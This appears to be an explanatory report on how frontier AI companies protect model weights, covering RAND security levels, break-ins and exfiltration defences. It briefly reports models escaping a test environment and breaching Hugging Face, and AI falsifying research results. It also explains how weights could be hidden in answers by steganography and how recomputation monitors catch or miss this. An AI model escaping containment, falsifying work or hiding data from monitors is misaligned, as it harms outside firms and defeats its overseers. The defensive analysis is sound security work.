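# Securing and Overseeing the Few Who Control Frontier AI

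## Why a few companies' security became a national-security question

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A handful of companies build these models, most of them in the United States. During 2026, the best of the models became able to break into simulated company networks without human help. The theft of ordinary source code mostly costs a software firm money, but someone who steals one of these models may gain a working attack tool. The security of a few private data centres therefore now matters to people who have never been the companies' customers.

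### What a frontier model consists of, and who holds it

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model. Even trillions of weights can fit on one consumer hard drive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes.

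Besides the weights, a company has the code that trains the model, runs it for customers and filters their requests. It also has algorithmic insight, meaning knowledge of how to train or run a model better. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents, but much of it is in the heads of researchers, who change jobs. Finally, a model needs chips. A top AI chip holds roughly 200 to 300 gigabytes in memory, so running one copy of Kimi K3 at that precision takes ten or more chips working together, and a company with millions of users needs far more.

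No single company holds all of this. The developer owns the weights and the code but often keeps them in someone else's data centre. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power. The roles also overlap, since these three cloud providers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose other three members are Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, according to its director's congressional testimony (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

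A controller is a person or body able to decide who uses a frontier model and for what. Executives are the obvious example because they set the terms of release. Privileged staff who can access the weights or switch off the safeguards have much the same power in practice, regardless of company policy. Cloud owners can cut a developer off, while chip suppliers have less direct control through their choice of buyers. Governments can restrict exports, buy access or ask for tests, and some already handle versions that the public never sees. For example, British and American government testers ran closed US models with the system-level safeguards disabled for their joint assessment of Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

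### How large the lead is

The usual way to measure the lead of closed models is to compare them with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and give customers access only through an interface they control. If today's best open-weight model performs like last spring's best closed model, the lead is about the time since last spring.

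Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged behind leading closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. Its researchers combine many benchmarks into one score. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous because the open model only has to win in 5% of statistical resamplings. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months. The six-month estimate may therefore be more accurate.

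Epoch's researchers also say their estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their makers cannot optimise them for, and because the leading closed-model companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, its private data may overstate the gap, because outside hosting can degrade an open model's performance.

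The estimated lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is slightly longer in cyber attack and defence, the field that worries governments most. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, by Epoch's Barry, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

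Even when open models trail closed ones by months, the difference in capability on any given day can be large. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In November the evaluation company Vals found a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives in Vals's simulated break-ins and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. On the harder of the two scenarios, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. These tests can only place the lag at roughly half a year, give or take a couple of months.

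### What the leading models can do to a network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines in which an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model finished it until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

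A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and had become the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower". Kimi K3, which came out in July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts. A model bound for open release had therefore succeeded soon after the leaders, but it was less reliable. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. On a separate test of building exploits for the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

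The Last Ones is an easy target, though. It has no active defenders, its builders planted an attack path, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted attack path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

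The result has many caveats, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of them. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. The range's machines had automated protection, but no human or AI was watching for attacks and responding. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A router error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

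Experts disagree about whether this should have been a surprise. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. Meserole told Congress that the same models were on a long-standing trend, citing an early-2025 forecast of software-engineering scores that turned out roughly right. The two claims rest on different measurements. A model that improves steadily at writing code and finding flaws can still go suddenly from failing a 32-step attack to completing it, because a single step it cannot manage stops the whole run.

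### Three ways a lead becomes a concern of state

Theft transfers the lead. The likeliest serious thieves are foreign intelligence services, with criminals behind them. A thief who copies the weights skips the cost of training and also escapes the safeguards, many of which run on the developer's own servers. Meserole reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents at every stage from scouting a target to carrying off its data. That is evidence of appetite and skill, and it does not show that any of them has stolen a frontier model. (RAND, an American research institute, grades protection from SL1 to SL5 according to which class of attacker it would stop.)

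Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. Meserole worries that the new model gains the ability without the safeguards, and that releasing it openly then passes that ability on to criminals of every kind.

The value of a theft depends on how far the stolen model is ahead. If open-weight models would match it in half a year anyway, stolen weights give a rival roughly a half-year advantage, and their value fades quickly. Stolen algorithmic insight may stay useful longer because it also helps with the next model. Everyone else loses time to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with the best closed systems can prepare, and a leaked model would end it immediately.

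A rival state that cannot copy a model, or fears what its owner will do with it, might settle for sabotage, which gains time by slowing the owner down and eroding its lead. The state could damage a data centre, cut off a supplier or corrupt the code and data used in training. There is much less public evidence of sabotage than of theft, but covert tampering with research still deserves some thought. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how an AI model that writes research code could falsify numbers, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. A hostile employee with the same access could do the same. Such tampering is hard to catch because researchers don't know the right answer beforehand.

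The controllers themselves could abuse their lead. An executive, an engineer with the right permissions, or a government that has secured access could use abilities that their targets cannot match to spy, coerce or gain an advantage over competitors. Transformer points out that researchers often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public product. The Zero Energy results describe models in roughly that condition. Controllers are therefore further ahead of the public than the gap between open and closed models suggests, because they have the strongest version earlier and without its guardrails.

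In July 2026, models that OpenAI was running internally without guardrails escaped from their test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and models. Nobody had ordered the attack, so it was not abuse in the sense above, but it harmed an outside firm while one of the models was still months from release.

### Tight control or wide release

Tightly restricting access to a model makes theft and misuse harder, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice abuse or resist it with their own tools. Releasing a model widely has the opposite effects.

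The argument for control starts from the permanence of release. AISI notes that once a developer publishes weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone can copy them, strip out the safeguards and run the model where no one can monitor it. Attackers also move faster than the people they attack. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because a hospital can't adapt within a week the way a ransomware gang can. Meserole argues for getting advanced cyber capabilities to defenders first, though he does not lobby for particular rules, and he expects small water, energy and health operators to suffer most from automated attacks. Some evidence already supports these concerns. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026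 experiment in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

Supporters of open models answer that defenders need models too, and need control over them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, a claim that Papadatos calls overstated. AISI acknowledges that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it and rely on it, because no provider can alter or withdraw it, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. AISI put the cost of a full attempt at one of its ranges at about $85 with the older closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek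 V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. The low price makes such attempts affordable both for small firms testing their own networks and for thieves.

Tight control also raises an objection about power, because everyone else must trust a few companies and the governments closest to them. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, lists concentration of power among the challenges of AI in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and calls for "responsible openness" and fair access to computing power and data. It is also hard to check whether that trust is warranted. California requires private risk reports, but Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that "there's no way to know from the outside" what is in them.

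Supporters of each position tend to overlook a weakness in it. Restraint binds only the companies that practise it, and Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their weights regardless. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, so restriction delays wider access to those abilities by months. Openness gives people the weights but not the chips to run them. A clinic or small ministry that downloads a 2.8-trillion-parameter model still has to rent hardware, quite possibly from one of the companies whose power the release was meant to reduce.

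The benefit of restricting access to a frontier model depends largely on whether defenders use the months this gives them and whether the people who control the model behave well during that time. A company can loosen a restriction later but cannot take back a release, which favours waiting, provided that someone outside the company can see what those people are doing.

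## Deciding how much protection a model needs

Restricting a model gains time only until someone steals it. How much a company should spend on preventing theft depends on who might try, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a theft would cause. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, tries to answer the first two questions and is the source of the scale from SL1 to SL5.

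RAND's researchers looked only at the weights, because a thief who has them and enough chips needs only a description of the model's design to run the model, and may be able to work that out from the weights. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because few engineers need to read them in full, while many have to know how the model is designed.

### How RAND's method works

The researchers began by sorting attackers into five classes according to their people, time and money.

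| Attacker class | People and time | Budget, up to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months; or one employee with few resources but real access | $1 million | SL3 |
| Standard state operation | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
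| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists, years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The two classes of state operation differ in frequency as well as size. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they run only a handful at top priority. A company that interests a foreign intelligence service should therefore expect standard operations to be routine.

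The researchers then listed 38 ways an attacker could get the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as running malicious code, stealing passwords, exploiting flaws in the system that controls access, or bypassing that system through a forgotten copy of the weights. Others are specific to AI. The rest involve eavesdropping, physical entry, suppliers, and the bribery or extortion of staff. The researchers kept a method if they found a real case of its use, if several experts vouched for cases that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

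RAND then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route, which gave 190 scores from 1 to 5, each standing for a band of 20 percentage points. For example, it gives an amateur a chance of under 20% of finding and using an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and a top state operation a chance of over 80%. Money matters less for some other routes, such as tricking staff, where even an amateur has a 40–60% chance of making some progress. Bribery is beyond amateurs and lone professionals, but a crime syndicate has a 60–80% chance of success.

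RAND's percentages estimate the chance that an attack brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, and not the chance of losing the model. If a theft needed three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed about a third of the time. RAND also assumes the target is an average technology company with protection at SL1, so a better-defended company should do better. But each score is for a single operation. Ten independent operations, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

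The last step turns the scores into security levels. A defence against an attack route first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that route. Planting a job candidate inside a company, for example, scores 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and 3 for a standard state operation, so defences against it start at SL4. Defences against bribery start at SL3. The researchers then adjusted the lists with experts, partly to add backups in case one defence fails. A company at SL3 has to assume an intruder may already be inside, while SL5 calls for, among other things, a completely isolated network for the weights. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

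All of this rests on expert judgement. The researchers interviewed 32 people, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and most commented on only a minority of the scores. The published scores are a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about states, where the uncertainty matters most. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warns that its scores may be too low, because victims often take years to discover state intrusions, most of which never become public.

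A company can use the scale to work out what it must build to stop a particular attacker, but RAND deliberately does not say which attacker a given model needs to withstand. That decision belongs to the companies, or to a government that chooses to make it for them.

### What companies have promised

Companies set out their decisions in safety frameworks, which require a certain standard of protection once a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning that it can do something specified as dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. RAND examined such policies in 2024 and found that they often named the attackers a model should withstand but had no concrete plans for the security measures.

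By 2025 the promises had become more specific but still differed a good deal. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 in May of that year because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The standard covered attacks by criminal groups and most insiders, but not by states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that would greatly help cyber attackers and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI required stronger security for models at its "High" threshold. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it said it would halt development until it had worked out what security such a model needed.

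RAND's own criteria give reason to question Google DeepMind's choice of SL2 for cyber capabilities. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Foreign intelligence services would also most want the kind of model that can break into company networks, and SL2 is two levels below the one meant to stop their standard operations. A defender of the choice could reply that a thief's advantage would fade within months as open-weight models catch up.

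The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that grades AI companies on safety, gave its best overall mark in summer 2025, a C+, to Anthropic. The mark covers much more than security, so it is weak evidence of how well the company protects its model weights. More fundamentally, the companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

Some security promises have no threshold. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said it would use AI to check code changes, sort security alerts and search its own systems for ways in, and that it would keep investing in basics such as network isolation and access controls (Help Net Security, *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, 2026). These are sensible measures, but it is hard to hold a company to a list of activities that doesn't specify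 which attackers the company expects to stop.

### What is known about actual security

No outsider has published a measured security level for any of these companies, so the estimates are loose. In 2024 RAND named seven measures that companies should take first, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and a programme against insider threats. None was in wide use, although RAND thought companies could achieve all of them within a year. RAND later extended the method to algorithmic insight in a study that says most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, told the New York Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees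 Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

Known break-ins give firmer evidence. In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the design of its models. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* reports that the forum was separate from the company's other systems and that the intruder found no login details for them. Executives told staff and the board that April but kept the details from the public, because the break-in had not affected user or partner data. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder had no ties to a foreign government and posed no threat to national security (Portfolio, *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára*, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, disagreed and sent board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

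In a deeper break-in at OpenAI in July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI, working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, took over staff accounts and reached the company's internal code. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that this took them less than 72 hours, and *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (InfoCity, 2026) puts the cost of the AI model they used at under $3,000. The researchers proved their access by proposing a harmless change to the code, and say they stopped there without studying or downloading it. *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* (Tom's Hardware) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours and paid the researchers $6,500. The payment covered only part of their work because the public forum through which they got in was outside the bounty programme.

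On RAND's scale, that is roughly the effort of a professional opportunist, though it came from three people working for days instead of one working for weeks. It does not prove that OpenAI as a whole was below SL2, since a system at that level only has to stop most such attempts. OpenAI also says its weights are not in the code store the researchers reached. But the case suggests that RAND's budgets are out of date. The researchers used a version of Claude Opus 5 with some restrictions relaxed for approved security work, and had failed with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. If a better model can make a failed attempt succeed, a company's security level can fall even when its defences stay the same.

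Anthropic had a similar experience that autumn. Researchers at the start-up Cathedral Systems tried for several days to break in directly and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in through flaws in other firms' business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data and internal messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic says the agents did not reach source code or weights, that its monitoring noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

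The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic believes that Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the rules of the reward programme by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral, which sells security services to the US government and so stands to gain from alarm about security, says it kept its data access to a minimum. According to Inc. Russia, Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, examined the findings, called them serious and thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic manages outside software. His view deserves some weight because it doesn't depend on which company is right about the rules.

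OpenAI employees had been warning executives and the board of such weaknesses since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Reuters reported in November 2026 in an article carried by NDTV. It cited five people familiar with the matter. Some employees came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's main code store could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The store's size may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it. Employees also complained that researchers often modified internal testing tools without a security check.

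OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. Its recent actions suggest it saw a problem. According to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. In November OpenAI announced a security drive with Cathedral, the firm that had just broken into its competitor, and raised its top reward for reported flaws to $172,000 (its post appears in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*).

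Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. Thieves have taken related material, though. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing confidential AI documents for China's benefit. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals stole datasets in October from Fireworks, a company that runs AI systems for others. RAND also counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024. The lack of a confirmed theft is mildly reassuring about criminals, who tend to sell or publish what they steal, but much less so about states, which would keep a theft secret.

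### Trading speed for security

Companies mostly know how to improve their security, but doing so slows them down. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. According to DT Next, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

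A simple calculation shows when extra security is worth the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a four-month lead over its nearest rival and would lose all of it in a theft. Extra security would cut the yearly chance of theft from 30% to 10%, but slow development by 5%.

The slowdown costs 5% of 12 months, or 0.6 months of progress a year. The lower chance of theft saves 20% of four months, or 0.8 months a year on average. The company therefore gains 0.2 months, about six days. If the slowdown were 7%, the cost would rise to 0.84 months and the security would no longer pay for itself. The break-even point is a slowdown of about 6.7%. In general, the extra security is worthwhile if

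12 × slowdown < (old chance of theft − new chance of theft) × months of lead.

Nobody knows these inputs well enough to settle such a close result. RAND's scores don't give the yearly chance of theft, because they describe single steps against an average company. The slowdown is just as uncertain. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity most. Some insisted that a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, so that more of them could keep their access. The result also depends on the size of the lead. With a lead of only two months, the same security would save 0.4 months and fail the test even at a 5% slowdown.

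Some of the factors this calculation omits make security look less valuable than it is. A company that never notices an intruder may lose its next model as well. Poor security also causes delays of its own, and OpenAI slowed some of its development after its models' break-ins. Other omissions make security look more valuable than it is. A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model at scale, and the company keeps the researchers who will build the next one, so a theft may not eliminate the company's whole lead.

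By far the largest omission is the harm that thieves do with the model. If the public would give up ten months of AI progress (another invented number) to avoid the attacks that a stolen model makes possible, each theft would be as bad as losing 14 months of progress instead of four. Cutting the chance of theft by 20 percentage points would then save 2.8 months a year, enough to justify a slowdown of up to 23%. The company bears the slowdown, but most of the harm falls on hospitals, water utilities and other targets. A company that considers only its own lead will therefore choose less protection than the public would want, even if it gets the calculation right.

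This is the best argument for a common requirement. A company that slows down by 5% on its own loses ground to its rivals, but if all of them slow down equally, their relative positions hardly change and the pressure DePue describes is much weaker. However, the requirement would have to cover foreign competitors to work fully, and developers that publish their weights have nothing left to protect after release.

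The decision is harder still because some of the changes needed for SL5 could take years, while new models arrive every few months. If a company waits until a model crosses a threshold to start building defences, it will have a dangerous model before those defences are ready. RAND generally advises companies to prioritise getting the lower levels working well, but to start the slowest parts of the higher levels at the same time if they will need them within a few years. Companies should therefore aim for the level that suits the models they expect to have when the work is finished.

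## Keeping models and methods from being copied

Once a company knows which attackers it has to stop, it can work out which defenses to build. An attacker might copy a model's weights, learn the methods used to build it, or use its answers to train another model. Copying the weights is the easiest of these to prevent.

Two plans from 2026 set out how to guard them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, contains 262 controls (specific safeguards or rules) against criminal groups and insiders. RAND adapted them from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue. They address 31 attack routes that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND thinks a company can introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months.

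*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims higher, to defend against the top operations of the most capable states. Its first draft builds on the same NIST catalogue. The web version, updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families, far fewer than RAND's plan, because it covers only the work that must start years ahead. A company would also need most of the controls in existing standards for high-security government systems.

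### Fewer copies and fewer readers

A company first has to find every copy of the weights. Copies build up in normal work because training software saves snapshots at intervals, engineers move a model to a test machine and forget about it, and every data centre that serves customers needs its own. Each copy should have an owner and a deletion date, and the company should keep the ones it still needs in as few places as it can. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure), a company with 50 copies would have about a 40% chance of losing at least one, compared with about 5% for a company with five. In practice the risks are not independent, because a flaw in a shared access system exposes every copy at once. A company that centralises its weights must therefore also guard the central store much better.

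The next step is to cut the number of people and programs that can read those copies. A RAND list of basic controls includes encrypting the weights and granting access according to people's roles and privileges. Most staff only need to send requests to the model, which they can do without being able to read the weights. Programs need the same scrutiny as people, because anyone who takes over a program that can read the weights can read them too.

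Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that contain only the systems that must read them, such as those for training and running the model. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed could run there. This would slow down researchers who study a model's internals by trial and error, because each new attempt would have to wait for testing and signing. Two people would have to approve any sensitive operation, at least one of them from the most closely vetted group of staff. Experiments that AI models write themselves would run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges.

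People outside an enclave still need interfaces to send requests and receive answers. An interface is safest when it accepts only a few kinds of request in a strict format and has no command that returns weights. Incoming data also needs checking, because prompts, datasets and code can contain content designed to subvert the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing what the software flags. They acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough against skilled attackers.

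### Limiting what can leave

If an intruder gets past all of these defences, the size of the weights is still an obstacle. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in about 13 minutes, possibly before anyone has read the first alert. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfer takes 11.6 days. The table also gives times for a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights.

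| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 32 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 324 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 8.9 years |

The right limit depends on how long the weights stay valuable. If open-weight models catch up in six months, a limit of about 63 kilobytes a second would keep a thief from finishing a 1-terabyte copy before then. A careful company would set it lower, because a thief can shrink the copy by storing the weights less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the copying times in the table halve, though the model loses some quality. The limit must also apply to all exits combined, or a thief could send a different part of the model through each one.

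Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, so that it holds even if nobody detects the intruder. Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted physical media. To stay under the limit, a company could remove the model's reasoning text from its answers or send only summaries of results. It could also have the model write high-level plans for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. Training one model across several sites would be much harder, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying the updates between sites once a day on physical media, an idea they call speculative.

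All of this assumes that the model is much larger than its legitimate output, which is not true of servers that answer the public. Suppose a company's servers produce a trillion tokens (short pieces of text, here about four bytes each) a day. That is 4 terabytes of legitimate output, four times the size of the model. Any limit would have to allow an average of 46 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy out the weights in six hours. The SL5 draft avoids the problem because its network has no outside connections. Its main use case is a company that uses its best model for internal AI research. Such a network could suit a model the company keeps to itself, but most companies also need to sell access to their models.

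### Checking answers for hidden data

An intruder on a public server could steal the model's weights through steganography, which means hiding data in something that looks innocent. This is a more serious risk than sending the weights as a long string of numbers, which a simple filter could spot. At many points in a sentence several next words are plausible, so the compromised server could encode the weights in its choice of words. Customers would see ordinary answers, and an accomplice with an account could collect them and recover the weights.

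*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes catching this by recomputing a random sample of answers. The check relies on being able to repeat a model's random choices. The model gives every possible next token a score. In one common method, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that a second computer can reuse. With the same model, prompt and seed, the second computer should pick the same tokens.

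The company therefore logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, well-guarded server takes a random sample from the log and checks whether a trusted copy of the model would have chosen the same tokens. The server can check every token of an answer in a single pass, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating the answer again one token at a time.

Even honest reruns sometimes give different outputs. Chips round numbers and may add them in a different order on each run. When two tokens have almost the same score, the tiny difference this makes can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found this kind of uncertainty at about 2% of positions. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to hide data in those positions.

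If the checker would accept A different tokens at some position, the attacker can leak at most log₂ A bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. If two tokens are acceptable at 2% of positions and only one elsewhere, the limit averages 0.02 × log₂ 2, or 0.02 bits per token. An attacker who could choose freely from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could send 17 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues use the 2% figure only as a simplification, because an attacker might find prompts that leave more positions uncertain.

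They tested the method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, it held the possible leak below 0.5%, which slows a thief by a factor of at least 200. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The protection weakens as traffic grows. At the 4 terabytes a day in the earlier example, the same slowdown lengthens the theft from six hours to only 50 days.

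The paper is less clear about the rate of false alarms, which its abstract puts below 1% and its introduction at 0.01%. Even the lower rate would wrongly flag 100 million tokens a day if the company checked all trillion, so no security team could investigate each one. The team would have to combine evidence from many tokens, and Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show how much this choice matters by testing the obvious rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the earlier method would class as dangerous. Against an attacker who did not know the seeds, the rule missed every attack and raised an alarm on every stream of honest traffic.

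Their own method looks at whole answers. It flags an answer if any token differs from the recomputed one by more than rounding would easily explain, and it compares how often this happens with how often it happens in traffic known to be honest. An evidence score starts at 1, rises after each flagged answer and falls after each clean one, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts and software stay similar to those used to calibrate it. On all four models tested, the method caught every attack by someone without the seeds, after a median of six to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

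An attacker who does know the seeds can find the near-ties and hide data only in them. On a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, the monitor caught every attack that sent 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the monitor caught no attack within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest repeats of that model already differ more widely. At that rate, an attacker who controlled every server in the trillion-token example could send 3.8 gigabytes a day and would need about 260 days to steal a 1-terabyte model. Recomputing can therefore make the theft of a huge file very slow, but it does little to protect a small secret such as a 256-bit encryption key, which would take only about 8,400 tokens to send, the length of a few long answers.

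The scheme also requires that the attacker cannot change the logs, predict which answers the company will check, or choose the seeds. The checking server holds a copy of the weights too, so it becomes another target. It is easier to protect than a public server because it only has to send out a verdict, so a very low limit on outgoing data works well. The acknowledgements of the first paper mention someone who has implemented the scheme in real-world settings, but the published results all come from open models much smaller than frontier models.

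### Encrypting the weights while they are in use

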